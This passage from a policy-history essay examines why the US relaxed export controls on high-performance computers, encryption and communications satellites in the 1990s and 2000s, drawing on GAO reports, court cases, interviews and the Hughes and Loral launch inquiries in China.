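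In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, which on paper is the combined rating of forty computers at 1,750 MTOPS each. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000. It was ten times the civilian limit at the time of the committee's report and still two and a half times the limit of 28,000 MTOPS set in August 2000. Livermore's analysts estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". In December 2000 GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

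Adding up the ratings exaggerates what a cluster can do. MTOPS depends mostly on how fast a processor runs and barely reflects the time it spends fetching data from memory. In a cluster, the machines also spend time handing out tasks and waiting for one another's results. If the forty computers above spent half their time waiting, they would do the work of only twenty. Livermore's analysts estimated that clusters could reach up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. Some problems cannot be divided because each step depends on the one before, and some battlefield tasks need answers too quickly for a cluster to be practical.

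Clusters were also harder to run than to build. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a working computer centre has to schedule hundreds of problems and move data between computers, disks and long-term storage. The makers of large computers supplied software for this, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of the work by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would be less of a problem for India and China than for the United States, because both had plenty of skilled, inexpensive labour. One Indian computer centre that the Commerce Department had already listed as a weapons risk was advertising its own cluster design.

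US officials disagreed about how much clustering mattered for export controls. According to GAO, by 2002 two Defense Department offices held that clusters could exceed 190,000 MTOPS and had made all computer controls ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the department's own export control agency thought that countries of concern still faced serious obstacles. An October 2001 Defense study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American stand-alone computers and did not justify lifting controls on every class of machine. The State Department replied that clusters could handle the vast majority of tasks and that Los Alamos and Livermore were also moving towards clusters.

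The State Department had the better argument on nuclear weapons design, which a well-staffed laboratory can do slowly because it seldom needs an immediate answer. The Defense Department study is more convincing on time-critical tasks and on problems that cannot be divided among computers. Even where a cluster would eventually do the job, a higher limit helped buyers by letting them order a complete, reliable machine with the manufacturer's software.

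Clustering also does little to explain how officials chose the limits. In his 2000 reports to Congress, Clinton discussed clustering but did not say that clusters had already passed the new levels. Officials based the limits on the processors that manufacturers expected to sell in the next six months, not on clustering. The Commerce and State Departments cited clustering prominently when they replied to GAO's criticism in July 2002, but the limit had already gone up to 190,000.

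GAO collected twelve ideas for replacing or supplementing the existing controls, including counting processors, monitoring exported computers remotely and restricting the equipment that links computers together. Most of the ideas did not address clustering. Restricting network equipment would have addressed it directly, but officials and companies thought the equipment was too cheap and too widely made to control.

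### GAO's objections to the justifications

Clinton's July 1999 report conceded that the newly released computers had important military uses, such as designing advanced aircraft and developing sensors to find submarines. It said the government would need to control them if they were not so widely available. This is strong evidence that the government did not relax the controls because it thought the computers were less dangerous than before.

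GAO objected that officials had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". When it asked Commerce to do so, the department replied that the terms required judgement. The officials' case was weakest for the eight-processor computer, on which they had based the new civilian limit. The Intel version had been on sale only since that summer, and customers had to go back to the manufacturer to add processors. The Defense Department said that manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor machines in the millions, but an industry forecast it had used put sales of eight-processor machines below 200,000 for 2000. Officials also cited German and Japanese competitors, although both countries had similar export controls.

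The justification for the next two increases was incomplete in a different way. The law required the President to address all potential military uses at the new level, and the follow-up Stanford study of 1998 had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Clinton's August 2000 report covered 22. The Defense Department agency that wrote this part of the report told GAO that it lacked the resources for its own review and had used three of the study's ten categories. The report also asserted that most tier 3 countries could make little military use of fast computers. Officials said they had based this on the same study, but the study said that the government had not provided enough information to judge.

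The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest support. Officials told GAO that it began with a letter from the computer makers' coalition in August 2001. The administration then told Congress that ten companies would be selling computers with 32 Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making one. The others planned to start later or not at all, and some saw no market for such a powerful computer. Unisys's director of government affairs was also co-chairman of the coalition that had asked for the change.

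Commerce could have tested the forecast with a foreign availability study, but its officials said they had not done one because industry had made its case informally. Demand was small in 2001, when Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. Japan, the other main exporter, sold none of these systems to China, Russia or India that year. American companies were therefore losing few sales to the licence requirement, although they feared losing more later.

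Defense officials told GAO that the figure of 190,000 MTOPS was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, rather than on the computers' military uses. Machines at or below that level met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. In April 2001, the Energy Department had reported that a computer with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. That report, the latest official assessment, suggested more danger from such computers, though the State Department argued that designers could do most of the same work on uncontrolled machines.

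Commerce replied that the coalition's letter was not the only reason for the review. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, wanted to remove computers from the common control list, and in December 2001 the European Union had proposed dropping the limit. This is some evidence that American companies might soon face less restricted competitors. In 2002, however, the Wassenaar limit was still 28,000 MTOPS, and GAO found that the higher American limit gave US exporters an advantage. The United States had opposed the proposal partly because the 1998 law required it to use MTOPS.

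In 1998, GAO had criticised the process without judging the new limits. This time it called the decision "analytically weak" and said it appeared premature. It suggested that Congress require officials to comply with the reporting law before changing the limits again, but later recorded that Congress had not acted.

### The new measure of 2006

By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS no longer measured computer performance well. Commerce convened a panel of experts in 2004, as GAO had recommended, and the panel agreed on a replacement called adjusted peak performance. Wassenaar's members adopted it in December 2005, and Bush set the American limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops in February 2006.

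A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second on numbers that may include fractions. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, then weights the result by type of processor, favouring vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. This weighting suited a period when clusters were available. In 2000 a Defense official had been most concerned about specialised machines from companies such as Cray and NEC, which could solve problems that clusters could not. Industry experts put sales of these machines at about 300 a year, few enough for officials to track.

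The new measure also loosened the controls. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Bush's report to Congress did not mention this. Officials had used a public ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers to judge what was available abroad, but they could not show how they had derived 0.75 from it. Defense officials admitted in interviews that they had not documented the steps adequately.

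The Defense Department argued that nobody could usefully list every military application, because there were too many and computers changed too quickly. This was a reasonable criticism of the reporting rule, which required a full list when an assessment of a few important uses might have been more informative. But Bush's report did not include such an assessment either, or mention any request by the administration that Congress change the rule. Later administrations raised the new limit several more times. In June 2017 President Trump delegated the reports to the Commerce secretary.

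### The countermeasures nobody studied

GAO told senators in February 2000 that the threat from an export depends on how well the United States can respond to what a potential adversary gains from it. For example, a rival's use of fast computers to design a quieter submarine would matter less if American forces could still detect it. Congress had already required part of this analysis in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000, which called for an annual report on sensitive exports and any countermeasures they made necessary. The requirement covered only licensed exports, so it left out the ordinary computers that buyers could cluster.

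In December 2000 GAO recommended that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures, if any, the country needed against military gains from licensed and unlicensed computers. Defense and Commerce said this was unnecessary. Commerce argued that the best countermeasure was to make sure the American military and its suppliers kept access to advanced computers. Defense said it continuously assessed the military capabilities of potential adversaries. Neither told GAO whether Defense had identified a threat from fast computers or done anything to counter one.

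The exchange is unusually direct evidence against defensive maturity as a reason for the relaxations. GAO had asked the Defense Department to find out whether the country needed new protection, and the department declined while the government went on raising the limits. Commerce's reply has some force, since a country that stays well ahead can often absorb a rival's progress. But a general lead offers little protection against a country that uses a faster computer to improve its nuclear warheads. Defense may have had secret countermeasures, though GAO recorded no official who relied on one to justify a higher limit. When GAO returned to the subject in June 2006, Defense had still not carried out the recommendation.

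## Encryption: the end of most US export limits in 2000

The Defense Department declined to study countermeasures to fast computers, but it helped lead the effort to relax controls on encryption. In September 1999, soon after the first of the later increases in computer thresholds, the Clinton administration announced that it would let American companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign buyers. It also promised money and legislation to help intelligence agencies and the police cope with the result. Most of the promised protection did not yet exist, and officials had other reasons to give way. The decision is therefore a weaker example of defensive maturity, in which better protection makes wider access safer, than it first appears.

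### Key length and the interest in weak exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A 56-bit key, with 16 more bits, has 65,536 times as many.

If the scrambling method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until the text becomes readable. In January 1997 it took 3.5 hours to break a 40-bit key this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. At the same rate, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years. But computers can share the search, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later used a network of nearly 100,000 PCs to break a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Even a shared search would take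 far too long to break a 128-bit key, which has nearly five billion trillion times as many possibilities as a 56-bit one.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted exported products to stay weak enough to break. But even weak encryption was a problem for the agency if enough people used it. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but when many do, the equipment cannot pick out the important messages and its disks fill up. The NSA therefore had to worry about encryption by ordinary businesses as well as by spies and terrorists.

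The police feared they would get a court order for a wiretap and then hear only noise. In a classified 1992 report, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities", according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*.

American law never limited the encryption that people could use within the United States, but the export rules had much the same effect. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a separate, weaker version for export was expensive, and foreign customers would know that they were getting an inferior product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Diffie and Landau believe that by the 1990s the government valued the controls at least as much for their domestic effect as for their effect abroad. Both worked for Sun Microsystems,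 which wanted looser rules, but the Congressional Research Service also describes export controls as the government's indirect way of influencing the domestic market.

### From 40-bit exports to key escrow

For most of the Cold War, the United States treated nearly all encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer, which was impractical for software sold through shops and dealers. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up approval of products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month.

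The government next tried to offer strong encryption that it could still read. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a microchip that encrypted telephone calls with 80-bit keys. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the Treasury and the other at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Police with legal authority could ask the two agencies for their halves. With both, they could recover the key to a call from a block of data that every call carried, called the law enforcement access field, and listen. Storing a copy of a user's key with someone else is called key escrow.

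Vice President Al Gore thought the plan resolved the conflict "elegantly", according to Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer. But only two of the 320 public comments on it were favourable, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) report in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history published by the think tank New America. Critics did not trust the government to hold the keys, and companies expected foreign customers to refuse a product that Washington could read. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could get round the access field by trial and error and keep the strong encryption, which would have left the police unable to listen even with the escrowed keys.

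Officials then proposed that private companies hold the keys instead, and renamed the idea "key recovery" to stress its usefulness to people who had lost their own keys. In late 1996 they offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if the companies promised to develop key recovery. The licences ran for six months at a time, and the government would renew one only if the company was making progress. Once a product included key recovery, the company could export it with keys of any length.

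As part of the same package, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. This relaxed controls less than it appeared to, because the staff who handled the licences moved from the State Department with the work, and the Justice Department gained a say in the decisions. The package's main concession was the 56-bit limit, which was conditional.

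The bargain depended on other countries adopting key recovery too, because otherwise buyers could choose a foreign product without it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the idea in 1997, and the European Commission opposed it that October. In September 1998 the administration dropped the condition. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) also announced that it would be easier to export encryption with keys of any length to certain industries, including banks, insurers, health care providers and online merchants. By then, according to Diffie and Landau, users around the world expected 128-bit keys.

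| Date | What companies could export under the easier rules |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits, using approved methods |
| December 1996 | 56 bits with a promise to develop key recovery; any length with key recovery included |
| September 1998 | 56 bits without key recovery; any length to certain industries |
| January 2000 | Any length to non-government buyers; retail products to governments as well |
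| October 2000 | Any length to the governments of the European Union and eight other countries |

### The January 2000 rules and what stayed controlled

The administration announced the main change on 16 September 1999 and published the rules on 14 January 2000. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), allowed companies to export any encryption product to individuals, businesses and other non-government buyers. Key length now had little effect on whether a product could be exported. Companies could also export retail products, those sold widely and not tailored to each customer, to foreign governments.

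The United States still banned encryption exports to the seven countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Companies still had to submit each product for one technical review before exporting it, and to report where they had sent products with keys above 64 bits. They also needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments.

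The definition of retail left out products meant to protect large communications networks. Diffie and Landau note that national communications systems are the main target of American interception. The government thus gave up most of its control over the products that individuals and companies used, and kept it where encryption could most hinder the NSA's interception. When a reporter asked about the licences for government buyers, Commerce Secretary William Daley cited foreign policy considerations. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it," according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999).

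Some of the remaining controls lasted only a few months. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption controls among its members and close trading partners, which would have given European companies an advantage over American ones. The United States announced matching changes on 17 July. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, a further rule under the same title, put them into effect that October. It removed the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government buyers for sales to the EU and eight other countries. Foreign competition is the best explanation for this step, because the United States acted within weeks of the European decision and covered nearly the same countries.

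### Foreign products and free software

The evidence of foreign competition before 1999 comes mostly from product counts. In 1993 a software publishers' association found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, counted 656 foreign products from 29 countries in 1997. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries and judged them comparable in quality, on average, to American products.

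These surveys show that foreign suppliers existed, but not how much they sold. The researchers could confirm strong encryption in at least 167 of the 800 products. Supporters of the controls replied that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than advertised. The surveys also had no legal force, because the government had exempted encryption from its foreign availability procedure. Still, the evidence of foreign competition was much stronger than GAO had found for supercomputers.

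A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that business customers would not buy programs without encryption. American companies had begun asking foreign partners to add the encryption for them, and companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had gained business as a result. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated that the export limits would probably cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. That forecast included indirect effects such as slower growth of the internet, so it is weak evidence of actual lost sales.

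Free software posed a different problem, because users did not need a foreign supplier. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export limit, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. By then MIT Press had published the program's full source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government had not tried to stop it.

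In March 1998 the large American company that had bought PGP used the same gap. It had a Swiss company write a separate version of the software from specifications in a book by Zimmermann, and a Dutch company sold the result under the PGP name. The American company believed this was legal because the books were legal exports and the Swiss company received no technical help.

The government could count supercomputers and inspect some of them, but it could not do this with software that anyone could copy for free. Operating systems with published source code made encryption even harder to control, because foreign programmers could add strong encryption after the software had left the United States. Officials who later considered export controls on AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, also had to deal with how easily software can be copied.

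Even so, the controls had not failed completely. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 participants in the debate, including several former officials, and found that few thought PGP had affected policy. It was too difficult for most people to use. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the government's working group on encryption, called it "background noise". Baker said that the NSA expected criminals and enthusiasts to write their own programs, and that small makers would leave mistakes it could exploit. The agency worried instead about good encryption built into large companies' products, which millions of people would use without thinking about it.

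By 1999 the export limits could not keep strong encryption from determined users, including the terrorists and drug dealers whom officials mentioned most often in public, but they still delayed its adoption by ordinary users. The delay was of some use to the NSA because widespread encryption would make interception harder, though officials seldom defended the limits openly on those grounds.

### The courts, Congress and the 2000 election

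Daniel Bernstein had challenged the controls as a limit on free speech. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he noticed that the government allowed exports of hash functions, which people use to check whether a file has changed, but restricted encryption. He wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption method. After years of failing to get permission to publish it, he sued the State Department in 1995.

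Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. That December she found the licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. After Clinton transferred control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, she also ruled against the new regulations. A federal appeals court upheld her decision on 6 May 1999, four months before the government changed its policy.

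The ruling was vulnerable. A Washington judge had dismissed a similar case in 1996, and another federal judge rejected a free-speech challenge to the export rules in July 1998. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. That hearing never took place because the court agreed to the government's request to declare the dispute moot under the new rules. Diffie and Landau believe that officials were relieved to avoid a Supreme Court decision.

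Former officials disagree about how much the lawsuits mattered. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that the court rulings were the main reason key escrow collapsed. McConnell said that policy papers for senior officials never treated the cases as important. Both were talking about the end of key escrow in about 1997. The government had more to fear from the lawsuits by September 1999, because the appeals court had ruled by then.

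The lawsuits' influence shows most clearly in a provision that the government added between an early draft of the rules and the final version. It allowed people to publish free source code online after simply notifying the bureau, which removed most of Bernstein's complaint. The case does much less to explain why Microsoft could now sell strong encryption abroad, because the courts had not ruled that companies had a right to export finished products. The September announcement did not end the litigation. The ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules* noted at the time that the group was still representing Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, in another case about encryption code.

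Representative Bob Goodlatte had been trying since 1996 to pass the SAFE Act, which would have ended most of the export limits. By 1999 the bill had 257 co-sponsors, a majority of the 435 members of the House. But Clinton had threatened a veto, and overriding it in the House would have taken 290 votes if every member voted. Five committees had approved five different versions of the bill, two of which strengthened the President's power to restrict exports. McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted that the bill could explain the reversal, because opponents in the Senate could easily have blocked it.

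The bill could still have influenced the administration without passing. A floor vote in the House was approaching, and a veto would have set the President against a majority of its members and much of the computer industry. The administration changed the regulations instead, which let it keep the power to change them back. Hamre also preferred the new rules to the bill, which would have removed the technical review and the reports on where products had gone.

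The industry had campaigned against the export controls for years. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed Americans for Computer Privacy to fight them. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, had lobbied Clinton at a fundraising event in late 1997. Bidzos remembers Clinton telling him he had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution.

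Gore was also preparing to run for president in 2000 and wanted support from Silicon Valley, and Diffie and Landau think this mattered. McCullagh noted that Gore was in Silicon Valley around the time of the announcement, but thought technology executives cared more about internet taxes and their legal liability for the millennium bug. At the press briefing, Attorney General Janet Reno could recall about two meetings with Gore on the subject. No public record shows that the election decided the matter, but the election did give the White House a reason to settle the dispute in 1999 rather than later.

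Most of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought industry had done more than the courts, Congress or free software to end key escrow. Many had worked for one side or the other and were recalling events more than twenty years old. Their accounts also do not directly explain the decision of September 1999. Baker added that nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim that foreigners would refuse escrowed products.

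Lobbying alone does not explain the timing, because the government had resisted the same companies since at least 1993. By 1999 many more businesses depended on the internet and needed to protect payments and customer records. A panel of 16 experts, 13 of them with security clearances, had made this argument in a 1996 study requested by Congress. The panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended loosening export controls gradually without abolishing them. The administration did not follow this advice immediately, but the growth of online commerce made it harder to ignore.

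Officials changed the policy because they now saw greater harm in keeping encryption weak. They did not claim that encryption had become less useful to criminals. Reno had warned Congress about criminals' use of encryption as recently as July 1999, and in September she said the new policy would mean that "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption".

### Were the promised surveillance tools a substitute?

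Hamre was angry about a news report that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the technology industry. He told reporters that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had written the first draft of the new strategy. If they did, that is evidence that industry pressure was not the only cause of the change. But he was defending the decision after it was made, and his department may have drafted the plan partly because it expected something worse from Congress.

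He also gave a plausible reason for the department to want the change. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), the strategy that four senior officials sent to the President, stated that 95% of Defense communications travelled over public circuits or used commercial products. The department could not afford custom versions of everything. As Diffie and Landau argue, it needed manufacturers to build strong encryption into ordinary products, and manufacturers were unlikely to do so while they could not export those products.

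The strategy combined better security for government systems, looser export rules and help for law enforcement. Hamre called all three essential. They were at very different stages when the export rules took effect.

| Measure | Intended benefit | Position in January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $500 million for Defense network security | Protect the department's own systems | Already allocated |
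| New tools for intelligence agencies | Cope with the spread of encryption | Still to be developed, with funding to be requested |
| $80 million over four years for an FBI technical centre | Help police get readable evidence | In a bill that no member of that Congress ever introduced |
| Secrecy for decryption methods in court | Let police use the same method again | In the same bill |
| Technical reviews and export reports | Show the government which products were in use and where | In force |

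Cohen and colleagues described the $500 million as money for the Defense Department's own security, such as encryption and a system for confirming users' identities. These would protect the department's messages without helping anyone read a foreign government's. There was some confusion about this, and the technology journalist Rachel Chalmers reported that the money was for new surveillance techniques and that the administration had "paid off" the opponents of encryption exports.

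The legal powers were also modest. An early draft of the bill would have let investigators search for keys without telling the suspect at the time, but the administration removed this provision. Reno said the bill gave the police no new authority to obtain readable evidence, and that she was "hopeful" their existing powers would be enough. When reporters asked where the stronger tools were, she pointed to the FBI centre, which industry representatives had suggested to her the year before.

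The protections meant to replace the export controls were not ready. Hamre said that his department would have to develop new tools, which would require a large research programme, and that Congress must enact the law enforcement part of the plan. The government relaxed the controls anyway, and Congress never took up the bill. If officials had depended on these protections, they would have had good reason to wait for them.

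The promised tools look more like part of what the security agencies received in return for their agreement, and the controls that remained gave them a more reliable benefit. Technical reviews let the government examine each product closely, and Hamre said the export reports would help his department decide which tools to develop. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, later said that it was better for foreigners to buy American encryption than an Israeli, Russian or French product that Washington knew nothing about. Knowledge of the products would have been useful to an intelligence agency, though much less useful than being able to read the messages.

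The main uncertainty is what secret capabilities the government had. When a reporter asked whether it could read messages with keys longer than 64 bits, Reno said officials had studied the question and thought they would be able to get the evidence they needed, but she would not say how. Hamre said he could not discuss parts of the budget. The NSA may therefore have had a better substitute than the public record shows, though Hamre's statements about tools still to be developed suggest that it was at best incomplete.

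Unlike a supercomputer, encryption is itself a defence. A bank uses it to stop thieves from altering payments, and a company uses it to keep competitors from reading its plans. The export controls encouraged manufacturers to sell weak products everywhere, which left Americans more exposed to the criminals and foreign spies the government wanted to catch. Relaxing the controls was therefore a way to improve defences, rather than a step that better defences had already made safe.

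### Surveillance and weak ciphers after 2000

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were the first serious test of the new policy. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks later, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. They argued that records of who contacted whom, and from where, were often more useful against terrorists than the content of their messages, and encryption usually does little to hide such records.

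In 2013, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed much more about the agency's work. Under a programme called PRISM, which began in 2007, the NSA collected emails, chats and files held by large American internet companies. The programme had produced more than 77,000 intelligence reports. If a company can read its customers' messages, an agency can get them from the company without breaking the encryption that protects them in transit.

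Another programme, Bullrun, targeted the encryption itself. A 2010 British document described a decade of NSA efforts to defeat encryption commonly used on the internet, which dates the start of the work to about 2000. According to *The New York Times*, the agency had deliberately weakened an international standard for generating the random numbers that programs use to make keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however long they are. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument.

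The agencies did find ways to work around strong encryption. But PRISM began seven years after the export rules changed, and Bullrun seems to have started at about the time they did, so neither is good evidence that a substitute was ready in 1999. Like the old export limits, weakening a common standard also harmed Americans, because it exposed everyone who relied on the standard.

The police had less trouble at first than the FBI had predicted. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and publicly defended the Clipper chip, later said that the bureau "was not having all that much trouble" with encryption in the 1990s. Its complaints grew after September 2014, when Apple and Google announced that new phones would encrypt their contents automatically. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then dropped the case after an outside party reportedly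 found a way in. Baker told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that the NSA had been right about criminals and terrorists, and that the worst consequences were only beginning to appear. Many criminals may not have used strong encryption until it was automatic.

The old limits also left a weakness in ordinary software. Browsers and websites agree on an encryption method each time they connect, and in the 1990s engineers gave many of them a weak "export-grade" option so they could communicate with products sold abroad. After 2000 there was little reason to keep this option, but it remained in many programs.

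In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that used it. An attacker who controls part of the connection, such as a public wireless network, changes the browser's opening request so that the website offers an export-grade key. A vulnerable browser accepts the weak key even though it never requested one. The key is 512 bits long, but an attacker can break this type of encryption by factoring a large number, so the key is far weaker than an ordinary 128-bit key. By 2015 the factoring took hours. The attacker could then read passwords and other private information. FREAK affected Android and Apple devices connecting to hundreds of thousands of websites, and possibly millions.

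Two months later, researchers described Logjam, an attack that used a different weakness in the same system to force connections down to export-grade strength. Kehl and colleagues blame both attacks directly on the decision to have separate domestic and export versions. Software makers share the blame, since they had fifteen years to delete the old code. But they wrote that code only because of the export limits, and the people it put at risk in 2015 included the Americans those limits were supposed to protect.

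## Communications satellites: loosened, tightened in 1999 and loosened again in 2014

In late 1996, commercial encryption and commercial communications satellites both moved from the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items, to the more flexible Commerce Control List. Encryption stayed there, but Congress sent satellites back to the Munitions List in March 1999, after American engineers had helped China investigate a rocket crash. Satellites returned to the Commerce list in November 2014. By then the Defense and State Departments had assessed what other countries could do with them, which officials had not done for supercomputers before relaxing those controls in 1996.

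### Satellites, rockets and missiles

In the 1990s, American companies built most of the world's communications satellites, and some of their customers wanted a cheap launch on one of China's Long March rockets. Sending a satellite to a Chinese launch site counted as an export, even if its owner was Australian. The satellites could carry military messages as well as television, but most of the argument in Washington was about the rockets.

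According to Kan (2003), in *China*, a Congressional Research Service report, China's long-range CSS-4 missile also served as the booster for the Long March 2, 3 and 4 rockets. The same companies and engineers worked on both. Mounting a satellite on a rocket requires their makers to exchange technical data, and if the launch fails, they have a strong reason to investigate together. Advice that makes the rocket more reliable may also help the missile.

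President Reagan's administration accepted this risk in September 1988, when it decided to let China launch American satellites under agreed safeguards. After the Chinese government's violent crackdown on protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Congress suspended these exports but allowed the President to waive the ban. Presidents Bush and Clinton repeatedly did so.

### The transfers of 1992 and 1996

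In October 1992 the State Department gave up control of communications satellites that had none of nine sensitive characteristics. The rest stayed on the Munitions List.

A dispute in 1993 showed why companies cared which list a satellite was on. That August, the United States imposed sanctions on China for sending missile equipment to Pakistan. The State Department argued that the sanctions stopped all satellite licences, while the Commerce Department argued that they did not cover satellites. The heads of Hughes and Martin Marietta, two large satellite makers, lobbied the White House for an exemption. Norman Augustine of Martin Marietta wrote to Vice President Gore that the sanctions "present U.S. companies as an unreliable supplier". In November, Clinton let two satellites on the Commerce list go ahead but held back five on the State Department's list. Two months later, he exempted commercial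 communications satellites from the sanctions.

Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided in October 1995 that his department would keep its remaining control over satellites. Clinton overruled him in March 1996, and the transfer to the Commerce Department took effect that November. It covered commercial satellites even if they contained parts on the Munitions List.

Industry pressure is the best explanation for the 1996 transfer. The companies had lobbied for looser rules, the State Department had resisted, and Kan mentions no new assessment of the danger in a detailed chronology of these years. Critics later suspected corruption, because Bernard Schwartz, chairman of the satellite maker Loral, had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. The Justice Department's campaign finance task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced Clinton's later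 decision to approve a Loral satellite for China.

The Defense Department sent monitors only to launches that needed a State Department licence, so the 1992 transfer left three Chinese launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996 without Defense Department monitors. The first rocket exploded in January 1995, destroying the Apstar-2 satellite, and Hughes spent months investigating the failure with Chinese engineers. A single licensing officer at the Commerce Department cleared the company's report for release to China without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

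The Defense Department concluded in December 1998 that Hughes had given China enough know-how to correct its "oversimplified" mathematical models. It was most concerned about coupled loads analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a rocket and its satellite shake each other in flight. According to a Chinese rebuttal published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999), engineers everywhere used the same method to model a satellite for this calculation, and Americans and Soviets had openly published articles about it. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not answer the charge that Hughes showed Chinese engineers where their own use of such models was wrong.

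### The Intelsat 708 inquiry

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral, tipped over before it cleared the launch tower. It crashed into a hillside 22 seconds after lift-off and destroyed a village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but the real number was probably higher.

Chinese investigators blamed the crash on a broken wire in the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that tracks the rocket's orientation. Insurers wanted outside confirmation before they would cover more launches from China, so the Chinese launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead an independent review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and a German company, along with several retired experts.

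The reviewers met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing in April and May 1996. The reviewers had no export licence for this work, and no government monitor attended the meetings. The review team's secretary, a Loral engineer, faxed a draft report to China on 7 May. A Defense Department export analyst learned of the review about a week later from an article in *Space News*, and the government ordered the companies to stop.

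The record of the inquiry contradicts Loral's 1998 statement that the reviewers had only checked and agreed with China's own finding, a "low-tech" matter of a bad solder joint. The reviewers noticed that this explanation did not account for all the flight data, named two other places where the fault could be, and recommended tests. Chinese engineers then tested all three possibilities, ruled out their original explanation and found the fault in one of the places the reviewers had named. The Defense Department thought it very likely that the review had led the engineers to it.

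American agencies disagreed about how much harm the review did. Air Force intelligence analysts and the Defense Department's export control agency concluded in 1997 that it had damaged national security, while a CIA analysis found no proliferation concerns. Several agencies that assessed the matter jointly in 1998 were less concerned about the faulty part than about Chinese engineers learning how Western companies diagnose failures, which could make all of China's rockets and missiles more reliable.

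China reported 27 successful launches in a row after October 1996 and through 2002. American help may have made a difference, but China also had strong reasons of its own to improve quality after several expensive failures. In May 1999 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported no evidence that American technology had reached China's deployed missiles, and judged that help from other countries had probably mattered more. It still concluded that the information would let China improve its present and future missiles.

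### How Congress reversed the relaxation

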